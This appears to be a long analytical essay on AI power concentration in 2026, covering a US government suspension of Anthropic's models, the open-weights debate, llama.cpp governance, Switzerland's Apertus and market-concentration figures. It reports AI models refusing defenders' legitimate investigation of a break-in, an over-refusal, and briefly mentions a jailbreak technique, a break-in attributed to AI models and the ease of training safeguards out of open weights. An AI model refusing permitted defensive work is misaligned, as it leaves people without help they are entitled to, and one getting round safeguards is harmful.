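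The government backed down in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to important new models.

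The order also affected OpenAI. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first released its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. Within two weeks, officials had influenced who could use the newest models of two leading developers, in OpenAI's case just by asking.

People who want frontier models in few hands can count the episode as a success. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the order could not have affected copies already in Canada or China. That would have been a relief to the Canadian employees, but a disaster if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared.

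Concentration does not always make companies obey the government. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic could refuse because it controlled the model, whereas an army can download an open-weight model and use it for the same purposes.

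### Whether to regulate the power or disperse it

The main reply is that society should regulate concentrated power rather than disperse it. Amodei argued for this in his June 11 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the day before Lutnick's letter. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) summarises his proposal as rules like those for aviation safety. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo tests run by qualified outsiders, and the government could block a dangerous model. He also thinks AI companies should have more separation of power than private firms usually do, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example.

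The next day, the US government blocked his company's model without any such system. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Konwinski also cites aviation, which he says became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He and Amodei each describe part of the industry. A few companies build most large airliners and regulators can ground the planes, but crash investigators also publish their findings and don't need the manufacturer's permission to investigate.

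To address the fear of a coup, regulators would have to inspect models while only the developer's staff are using them, because that is when exclusive access begins. A test before public release comes too late, and a company that never releases its best model would never face one. Regulators would also need their own expertise and computers. Anthropic has offered the government staff and compute for testing, which is useful, but an inspector who depends on a company's equipment is in a weak position to overrule that company.

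Regulators need limits too. If they can withdraw a model by sending a private letter, regulation gives officials the same power that worried people in June. A law could require regulators to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. It would also have to give them some independence from the president, because a regulator who takes orders from the president offers little protection against a presidential coup. Even a lawful recall would cut off every user at once, so hospitals and businesses would still need a second supplier.

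Congress has passed no law of this kind, and four non-profits have gone to court instead. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, citing cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might one day destroy humanity. They argue in the complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

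The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Bot Mutiny published its report the day after the filing, before any court had ruled or any defendant had responded.

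The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding alone to build something that could kill everyone, and giving more people the same systems would not address that objection. The industry's concentration also makes their suit easier to bring, because they can name most of the leading American developers in one complaint. They do not name Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the developers of the strongest open models could continue even if the plaintiffs won completely.

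## The case for open weights: competition and scrutiny

Advocates of open weights want to give the leading companies more competitors and let more people examine what those companies build, whereas the non-profits that went to court want to stop them. The advocates made this case in an open letter on July 24, 2026, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Published totals differ because Microsoft kept adding signatures to its own copy, which had more than 270 by August 3, including those of Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

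The signatories ask the US government to help start-ups and researchers get compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not mention China, although a Chinese model prompted the letter, and they do not promise to publish any models themselves.

### What the signatories claim

The simplest claim for open weights is that a hospital or a start-up can build on an open model without training one, and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that some models have to run where they are used. Sending a request to a data centre and back can take tens of milliseconds, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds. A closed developer could also sell a model that runs inside the car, but with open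 weights the carmaker doesn't have to find a willing seller. Most hospitals would still have to rent the largest models, such as Kimi K3.

The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and application builders. The developer of a closed model sets its price, while several hosts can sell the same open model and undercut each other. Michele Catasta is president of Replit, which signed the letter and builds its products on other companies' models. He told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Researchers can test this by checking whether prices fall after a comparable open model appears. K3's hosts mostly matched Moonshot's price on the first day, but one day is too short to test the claim.

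Supporters also claim that open weights protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service never holds the result, and may lose it if the developer retires the model. With open weights, the business can move its fine-tuned model to another host or run it on its own machines, where its data stays private. Anthropic's customers had reason to want this freedom in June, when Fable became unavailable overnight. Researchers can also measure whether many businesses would use it.

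Dario Amodei accepted most of this in Anthropic's reply to the letter. He agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Anthropic can lose sales to open models, so his agreement is better evidence than another signature from a company that profits from them.

He disagrees with the signatories about security. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Brookings gives an example from July, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's models. Its investigators first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The investigators then used a version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, and it helped them work out how the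 intrusion had happened.

The example shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders. Developers can address this by publishing weights or by giving trusted defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos, though a company under attack may have no time to apply for access to the closed model. The example doesn't show how much the same open models help attackers, which is the main point in dispute.

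The most ambitious claim is that openness makes AI safer. The signatories write that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei's reply addresses a stronger claim, that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop. Testing the more cautious claim would require comparing how many faults outsiders find in open and closed models, and how many of those are fixed.

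The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because a failure in any one of them would affect many people. Evidence can show how large each risk is, but how much of one to accept to reduce the other is partly a question of values.

The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison. The signatories call it a common and legitimate technique, and want the law to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but they don't explain how to tell the two apart. Distillation also matters for their claim about competition, because if the strongest open models owe much of their ability to it, they can still push prices down but depend on the closed-model companies they compete with.

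### Where the argument came from

The signatories begin their case with the programmers who published their code in the 1980s, when most software companies kept theirs secret. Their movement produced much of the software that now runs the internet.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) applied the same idea to AI three years before he criticised Fable's hidden limit. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

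Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, that is incapable of harm. To prevent misuse, a developer therefore has to keep the model to itself and offer the public only a restricted service. This leaves the developer's staff with something far more powerful than anyone else has. If AI becomes as important as its builders expect, companies, governments and criminals will try to get the full version too, by training their own or through bribery and theft. Howard feared that the few groups that succeeded could become more powerful than any state.

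He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead of its development. For example, people would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure equipment an attacker might need, such as machines that print DNA.

Howard admitted that an open model could never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose. He answered that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use the models to create and to protect. But one attacker in a million may be enough, as Bostrom worried, so Howard's argument also depends on the other 999,999 being able to stop that person. Howard thought there was time to find out whether they could, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast is hard to believe now that AI models are finding weaknesses in the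 internet's encryption.

Later in 2023, 1,821 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signers accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed technology, and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. Many were academics or campaigners with no model to sell, though employees of Meta and Mistral signed too. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models.

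Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known corporate case for open weights in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) suspected that Meta favoured openness because it had started late and wanted to disrupt its rivals with a free model. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg again argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, but he also called for American open models to be the best in the world, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

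This emphasis on the United States is the main change since 2023. Howard and Mozilla's signers wrote about society in general, while the July letter has American leadership in its title. The ATOM Project, a campaign for fully open American models, makes a similar appeal, arguing that open research produced the design behind today's language models and that the US is now losing its lead to China. Appeals to national leadership may persuade officials in Washington, but they give other countries little reason to prefer American open models to Chinese ones.

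The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (September 2026) also calls for more American open models, but for a narrower reason. It argues that they promote competition by giving users local control and lower costs. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that openness makes AI safer, because it doesn't depend on how well outsiders can find and fix a model's faults.

### Whether weights are like source code

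The safety claim relies heavily on the history of software. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Anyone can read, change and share open-source software.
2. As a result, many people find and fix its faults, which can make it more secure than software with secret code.
3. Published weights let outsiders examine and repair a model in a similar way.
4. Publishing weights can therefore make models safer too.

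Even for software, the second step doesn't always hold. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts traffic for much of the web, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but few people did. Still, open code has a good enough record that banks and armies rely on it, so whether the comparison with weights holds matters more than this exception.

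Howard wrote that "models are just software", and people can copy and run them as they would other software. But a programmer can also read source code. If a program fails to check a password, a programmer can find where the check should be, add it and test the result. Nobody can read through K3's trillions of weights to find the ones that make it write insecure code. Supporters of open-source AI recognise this difficulty. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU OSAID Statement* (2024), faculty members who endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition called AI "fundamentally more complex" than software and said that researchers had not settled how AI systems work.

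Outsiders can learn a great deal by experimenting on a model whose weights are open. They can run the same version thousands of times, measure what happens inside it and fine-tune it to see how easily they can remove its safeguards. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't replace the model halfway through the study. People who use a closed model through an ordinary paid service have neither assurance, and they usually can't look inside the model.

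Most open-weight developers keep their training data secret, though, which limits what examiners can discover. If someone had trained a model to serve a plotter, the clearest evidence might be in that data. The argument that openness lets many people examine a model is therefore stronger for fully open systems, such as AI2's OLMo, than for K3. Some advocates of openness agree that releasing weights is not enough. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for science and society.

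Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct one line and leave the rest of the program alone. Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which can change other behaviour and may miss variations of the same fault. Open-source programmers can also send corrections to a project's maintainers, who add them to the shared version. Open-weight models have no equivalent routine. When Perplexity reduced the censorship in DeepSeek's R1, it produced a separate model, and DeepSeek's original did not change.

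Howard and the July signatories also appeal to the rule in computer security that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. A lock maker can publish a lock's design because each customer still has a private key. An open-weight model's safeguards have no such key, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. The rule is a good reason to let outsiders test how a model's safeguards work, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will survive publication.

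Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) notes that the cost of training is another weak point in the comparison with software. Howard had hoped that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train open models, but frontier AI has since become more centralised. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed, with AI systems, which are growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres. A few companies or governments therefore have to pay for the strongest open models, and the supply depends on their reasons for paying.

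### What the signatories stand to gain

Many companies that signed the July letter would earn more if open models spread. OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to rely less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Forlini suggests that users of open models could therefore eventually become Nvidia's main market. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits when many smaller companies train and run models, because none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can rent out computers to run them. Replit gets cheaper models that it can customise.

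OpenAI's reasons for signing are less obvious, since it earns its money mainly from closed models. According to Forlini, it signed because it worries about officials deciding which models companies may offer. Officials had already influenced the release of GPT-5.6, and a ban on Chinese models would have set a precedent for more intervention. OpenAI and Google also gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

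Researchers also have a stake in this debate. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He thinks self-interest on all sides has made the debate shallow.

None of this shows that the signatories are wrong. Nvidia would profit from lower prices for AI models, but that doesn't affect whether open models lower them. It makes sense to rely less on the signatories' word and more on evidence that people without their interests could check, such as prices, customers' choices and the faults that outsiders find.

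A company's interests are a good guide to whether it will keep publishing models. Meta had given Llama away, but earlier in 2026 it kept its new Muse Spark model closed, and RTTNews reported that it planned to sell access to some developers. By August, after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Meta was promoting openness again. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Companies that had built on Llama kept their copies, but they could not download Meta's best model when Muse Spark came out.

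## The case that open weights alone do not spread power

Companies that had built on Llama couldn't make its successor. Some critics think most users of open models are in this position. These critics don't want a few companies to keep frontier models to themselves, but they doubt that publishing weights changes much while the same firms own the chips, data centres and tools.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this case in "Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters" (*Nature*, 2024). Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, summarise it as arguing that even the most open model does not let people participate meaningfully in AI if a few firms control the computing power needed to train and run it.

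In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) applies a similar argument to the letters of July 2026. He thinks the industry letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while the letter from frontier employees could make their companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules". On this view, a few companies would still direct AI even if everyone used it. These are predictions, and the employees did ask for government involvement, but Scott is right that neither letter proposed changing who owns the industry.

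### What a downloaded model still depends on

Suppose a start-up stops paying Anthropic and switches to Kimi K3. Its own computers can't run a model that large, so the start-up rents Nvidia chips from Amazon. Anthropic can no longer cut the start-up off or charge it more, but Amazon can, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors. The start-up can take the weights to another host, which is a real gain, but that host may also need Nvidia chips.

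A company that sells computing power can also profit from giving a model away, because people need computing power to run it. Free tools can help a company hire, since programmers may already know how to use them. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, two popular kits for building AI models, are examples. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that critics call such giveaways "open washing", but also says that smaller firms may be able to learn from open technology and catch up.

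Computing power stays unequal, and so does access to data and technical expertise, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) says creates hierarchies even among people who work with open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that a model's creators choose its values through the training data and the rules for its use. Open weights weaken that control, as Perplexity showed by changing DeepSeek's R1, but Perplexity needed staff and computers to do the work.

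Some of these dependencies are more immediate than others. A cloud company can close an account tomorrow, but a chip a university already owns will keep working even if Nvidia refuses to sell the university another. The critics' argument is therefore weakest for people who own their hardware.

### Who controls the software for running models at home

Many of these people use llama.cpp, a free program that runs open models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA without expensive Nvidia chips. The program can store each weight in about four bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 3.5 gigabytes. The computer has to read nearly all of that from memory for every token, which usually limits its speed more than the calculations do. A computer whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 14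 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

Lee, Li and Widder of the University of Texas at Austin examined 7,681 changes the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They recorded which part of the program each change affected and, where they could, who employed its author. Individual contributors made about 65 percent of the changes in the earliest quarters but about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over more of the work.

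The program now supports 17 types of hardware, which gives chipmakers with a small share of the data-centre market a way to compete. Nvidia still has a strong position. The program's code for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming system, received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as its code for Apple's chips. People outside Nvidia made most of the CUDA changes. AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads mainly added thin layers that translate CUDA instructions for their own chips.

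Nvidia's engineers also work on the code for Vulkan, a shared standard that works on many makers' chips. By 2026 they were making about half the changes to this code, up from almost none before late 2024. One addition used a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor asked whether a version for every maker's chips could follow. The addition did not slow other makers' chips, but Lee and colleagues worry that Nvidia is steering the open alternative towards its own hardware.

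The companies that publish models do little to make them run on llama.cpp. They made 6.7 percent of the changes related to their own models, while the core team made 34.4 percent and people whose employer the researchers could not identify made 30.2 percent. Some of those people may work for model developers, so the companies' share could be higher. Even so, a new model often reaches home users only after someone else has adapted llama.cpp to it.

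In February 2026, Hugging Face hired Gerganov and his core team. Its site was already the main place to find open models, and it had helped write the tools that convert them into files llama.cpp can read. llama.cpp can also download models directly from the site. The company's investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, though it reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate it. Lee and colleagues think Hugging Face is becoming a service that almost everyone who runs models locally must use.

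Counting code changes measures work rather than control, and Lee and colleagues do not describe a case in which Hugging Face or Nvidia stopped anyone from running a model. The code keeps its free licence, so programmers who dislike Hugging Face's decisions can copy it and develop their own version. But they would need people to maintain it, and Gerganov's small company had struggled to fund that work for the long term. The study supports a modest version of the critics' case, that free software needs somebody to pay for its upkeep and whoever pays gains influence over it. Lee and colleagues write that local use "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling".

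### Why critics want open weights and public compute together

One response is for governments to provide the computers. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that public computers and open weights each fail without the other. If weights are open but computers are private, anyone may inspect a large model, but in practice they need permission from whoever owns the chips. If a public computing centre offers only closed models, its operators decide who gets access, and the developer still decides what the model will do.

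Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, goes further and argues that half of this remedy can be worse than none, because powerful companies will adapt to the half that exists. For example, a cloud company might support open weights and then argue that no further reform is necessary. But Lovén offers no case in which this has happened, and K3 seems to be a counterexample to the stronger claim. Its users had no public computers to use, but they could choose among several hosts, which is better than having only one.

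He proposes tying the two together. A public computing centre could be required to offer open models, or a government could pay for training on condition that the developer publishes the weights. The European Union's AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource already aim to provide public computing. Lovén warns that such programmes also create gatekeepers, because someone has to write the rules for sharing computer time, and that national projects can end up serving a favoured supplier.

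The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, calls meaningful openness a key part of AI that serves the public. So these critics do not oppose open models. Most of what they want would cost much more than publishing a model's weights.

### What Switzerland got from Apertus

Switzerland has tried the combination with Apertus, a fully open model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre committed more than 10 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to Apertus and related models, and the universities' governing board also contributed funds. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, estimates that training the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

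The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. A critic quoted in SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* said the project cost ten million francs and called the result "a modern art performance". It is unclear what his figure covers, but it is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Llama 3.1 405B.

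The team released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026, the same day as the industry letter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger model with others on standard tests. Two of these are less than half its size: OLMo 3.1, which is also fully open, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has open weights only.

| Test (percent correct) | Apertus 1.5, 70B | OLMo 3.1, 32B | Qwen3.5, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
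| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 81.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |

Qwen scored highest even on questions about Switzerland. Apertus uses only openly available training data and leaves out websites that opt out of AI crawling, which probably makes it somewhat less capable. But OLMo is also fully open, so full openness can't explain why Apertus trails it on the first three tests.

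Some organisations still prefer Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, because its migration office handles personal papers in many languages. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages and valued knowing exactly what data it contained. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. People had downloaded the model more than four million times, though some of those downloads may never have been used.

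Others are waiting to adopt Apertus. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. According to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model*, the agency found clear improvements when it tested version 1.5 for ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about Zurich, but the public service runs on an OpenAI model.

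Apertus also shows how much a public project can still depend on private suppliers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a supercomputer from the American company HPE with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The team adapted Nvidia's software to train the model. SATW says Switzerland was lucky to have bought the chips before the US government restricted their export. The smaller model's values also depend partly on Alibaba, because the team used one of the company's Qwen models to judge how well the smaller model's answers followed the project's published charter.

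But these suppliers can't take Apertus back. Xu and colleagues report that a compressed version of the larger model fits on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a canton could run it in its own building. The Qwen judge also ran on the Swiss supercomputer, where Alibaba could not switch it off. Switzerland now controls the model it has, but it will need more chips and a bigger share of its public computers to catch up with the frontier. Ibrahim writes that Apertus already uses a significant share of those computers, and the project's community lead admits that people disagree about how to divide them.

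### What competition authorities could do

Some critics would use antitrust law, which lets authorities act against companies that merge to reduce competition or abuse a dominant position. A court might order a cloud company to host rival models on fair terms or to sell part of its business. Unlike open weights, such an order could directly affect the companies that own the computers.

As a smaller first step, Lee and colleagues propose that the US Federal Trade Commission investigate how far local AI depends on Hugging Face's file conventions and on code written for one maker's chips. The commission can require companies to supply information for a study, and it has already used this power to examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Lee and colleagues also want developers of large open models to show that their models run on at least one system other than CUDA, and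 they want public money to maintain programs like llama.cpp.

A study would cost little and might find problems that counting code changes would miss, but it would not reduce anyone's power by itself. A lawsuit could, though it might take years and end with a ruling about models nobody uses. Antitrust law therefore seems better suited to chips and cloud computing, where market positions tend to last longer than any one model. Hugging Face would be a difficult antitrust target because it gives most of its tools away and users can't easily show that they pay higher prices.

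The requirement to support other chips also has a drawback. Nvidia could meet it easily, but a university with a large model and a small staff might find it less work not to publish.

### Whether partial independence is worth having

Advocates of open weights can accept much of this and still think the critics ask too much. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of a model does not depend on the vendor's policies or financial health. Grogan also claims that companies selling frontier models have lost their advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rapid growth, but the point about control doesn't depend on that claim. No company or official could have withdrawn a copy of Apertus in Ticino the way Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026.

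A company may also benefit from open models it never uses. If it can credibly threaten to switch to one, its supplier has a reason to offer better terms.

The critics would answer that users who can keep an old model still have no say over the next one. The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. A hospital that runs the weights on its own server can keep using the model without the developer's permission, but it still can't decide what Nvidia, OpenAI or Moonshot will build.

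Evidence could settle part of the dispute. If open weights spread power, independent hosts should win a lasting share of the business as people switch to open models, and customers with a good open alternative should get better prices or contracts. If nearly all the money that leaves closed-model companies goes to Nvidia and the largest clouds, the critics will have the stronger argument.

When Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, Llama's users could turn to Chinese models. If the Chinese developers also stopped publishing weights, users would need someone else to train a competitive successor. Apertus is not yet close enough to the frontier to be one.

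## How concentrated the market is

Few companies could replace the Chinese developers as a source of strong open models. The concentration of the industry as a whole depends on which layer is considered and what is counted. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and three companies receive most of what businesses spend on models. Yet on OpenRouter, where customers choose among hundreds of models, open-weight models process most of the tokens.

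### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies disproportionate weight. A company with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while forty companies with 1 percent each add 40 points in total.

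Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal-sized companies. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized companies. A single company with more than about 42.4 percent of a market is enough to put the index above 1,800.

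Officials use the index to decide which mergers deserve a closer look. The score doesn't prove whether any company has raised prices or treated customers badly. It also depends on how the market is defined, and in AI the choice of definition can move the score from one side of the threshold to the other.

### Chips and computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It compares different chips by converting them into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

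Google is the largest owner, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* If the other four companies split their 46 percent evenly, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the index. An uneven split would add more, and so would the owners of the remaining 29 percent, but the total would probably stay below 1,800. Ownership of compute is therefore less concentrated than it might seem from the five companies' combined 71 percent share, though it is becoming more concentrated. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI cannot track every owner and attributes a significant minority of the chips to unnamed "Other" customers.

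The supply of chips is more concentrated. Google designs the chips that provide about three quarters of its compute, or roughly 19 percent of the world's total. The other four big owners rely mainly on Nvidia. If everyone outside Google gets just over half of their compute from Nvidia, and Google's remaining quarter also comes from Nvidia, then Nvidia's share is about 44 percent, which alone would put the market over 1,800. The real share is probably much higher, since "mainly" likely means well over half.

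Nvidia depends on its biggest customers too. It has disclosed that its top four or five accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, as Epoch AI notes. Losing one of them would hurt Nvidia, and Google and Amazon already make their own chips, so these customers have leverage that a university buying a few hundred chips does not.

Most of the best-known model developers rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google. The main exception among independent developers was xAI, which owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it. Ownership figures therefore show which companies could refuse to supply OpenAI, but not how much compute OpenAI has. To fill that gap, Epoch AI began publishing estimates in September 2026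 of how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

### Where investors put their money

Renting that much compute takes a lot of money, and investors have given most of it to very few companies. In 2025, a handful of frontier developers received nearly half of all venture funding, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the money invested in US start-ups.

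These percentages are more useful as a sign of who will be able to train the next models than as a measure of market share, because a biotechnology start-up that raises money isn't competing with OpenAI for customers. A new developer that wants to reach the frontier has to persuade investors to back it instead of two companies that already have the customers and the computing contracts. Those two companies can't spend the whole total freely, since much of it goes straight to the companies that own the chips.

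### Where the 88 percent figure comes from

People who say that three companies dominate the business market usually cite an estimate that the three received 88 percent of what companies spent on language models through programming interfaces. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a Menlo Ventures report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025). It consists of 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the other 12 percent.

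The three leaders' estimated shares contribute 40² + 27² + 21², or 2,770 points, to the index. The remaining 12 percent could add at most 144 points, if one company had all of it. The market was therefore about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal-sized companies. Any three companies with 88 percent of a market put the index well above 1,800, because even equal shares, which give the lowest possible score, contribute 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580 points.

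Menlo's earlier estimates show that the leaders' combined share and the index can move differently. In 2023 OpenAI had 50 percent, Anthropic had 12 percent and Google had 7 percent, a total of 69 percent. The squares of those shares add up to 2,693, and the other suppliers' 31 percent would have added to that. The three companies' combined share rose by 19 points in two years, but the index may hardly have changed, because OpenAI lost nearly half of its share as the other two grew.

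Menlo stands to benefit from its finding that Anthropic leads the market. It discloses in the report that it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Dataconomy adds that Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later one that valued the company at $61.5 billion.

Menlo's method leaves room for error even without bias. In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads used each model. Menlo then gave larger companies more weight and checked the results against published financial figures where it could. The spending estimate therefore rests mostly on what people remembered about use, and it covers only US companies.

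A survey by another investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), found a different leader. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI at about 56 percent of business spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey put a company it had backed in first place. Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a16z's respondents were already using models that Anthropic released in the autumn of 2025. Neither survey can settle which company led, but both found a highly concentrated market, since a 56 percent share alone adds 3,136 points to the index.

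These figures are also getting old. Menlo put total spending on model interfaces at $12.5 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions, but the market has grown so fast that each company's share may have changed since 2025.

Menlo estimated that open-weight models had 11 percent of the business market, down from 19 percent a year earlier, and attributed part of the fall to the lack of a major Llama release since April. Chinese open models accounted for about 1 percent of total use, though some well-known companies relied on them. Airbnb, for instance, relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for the AI features its customers see.

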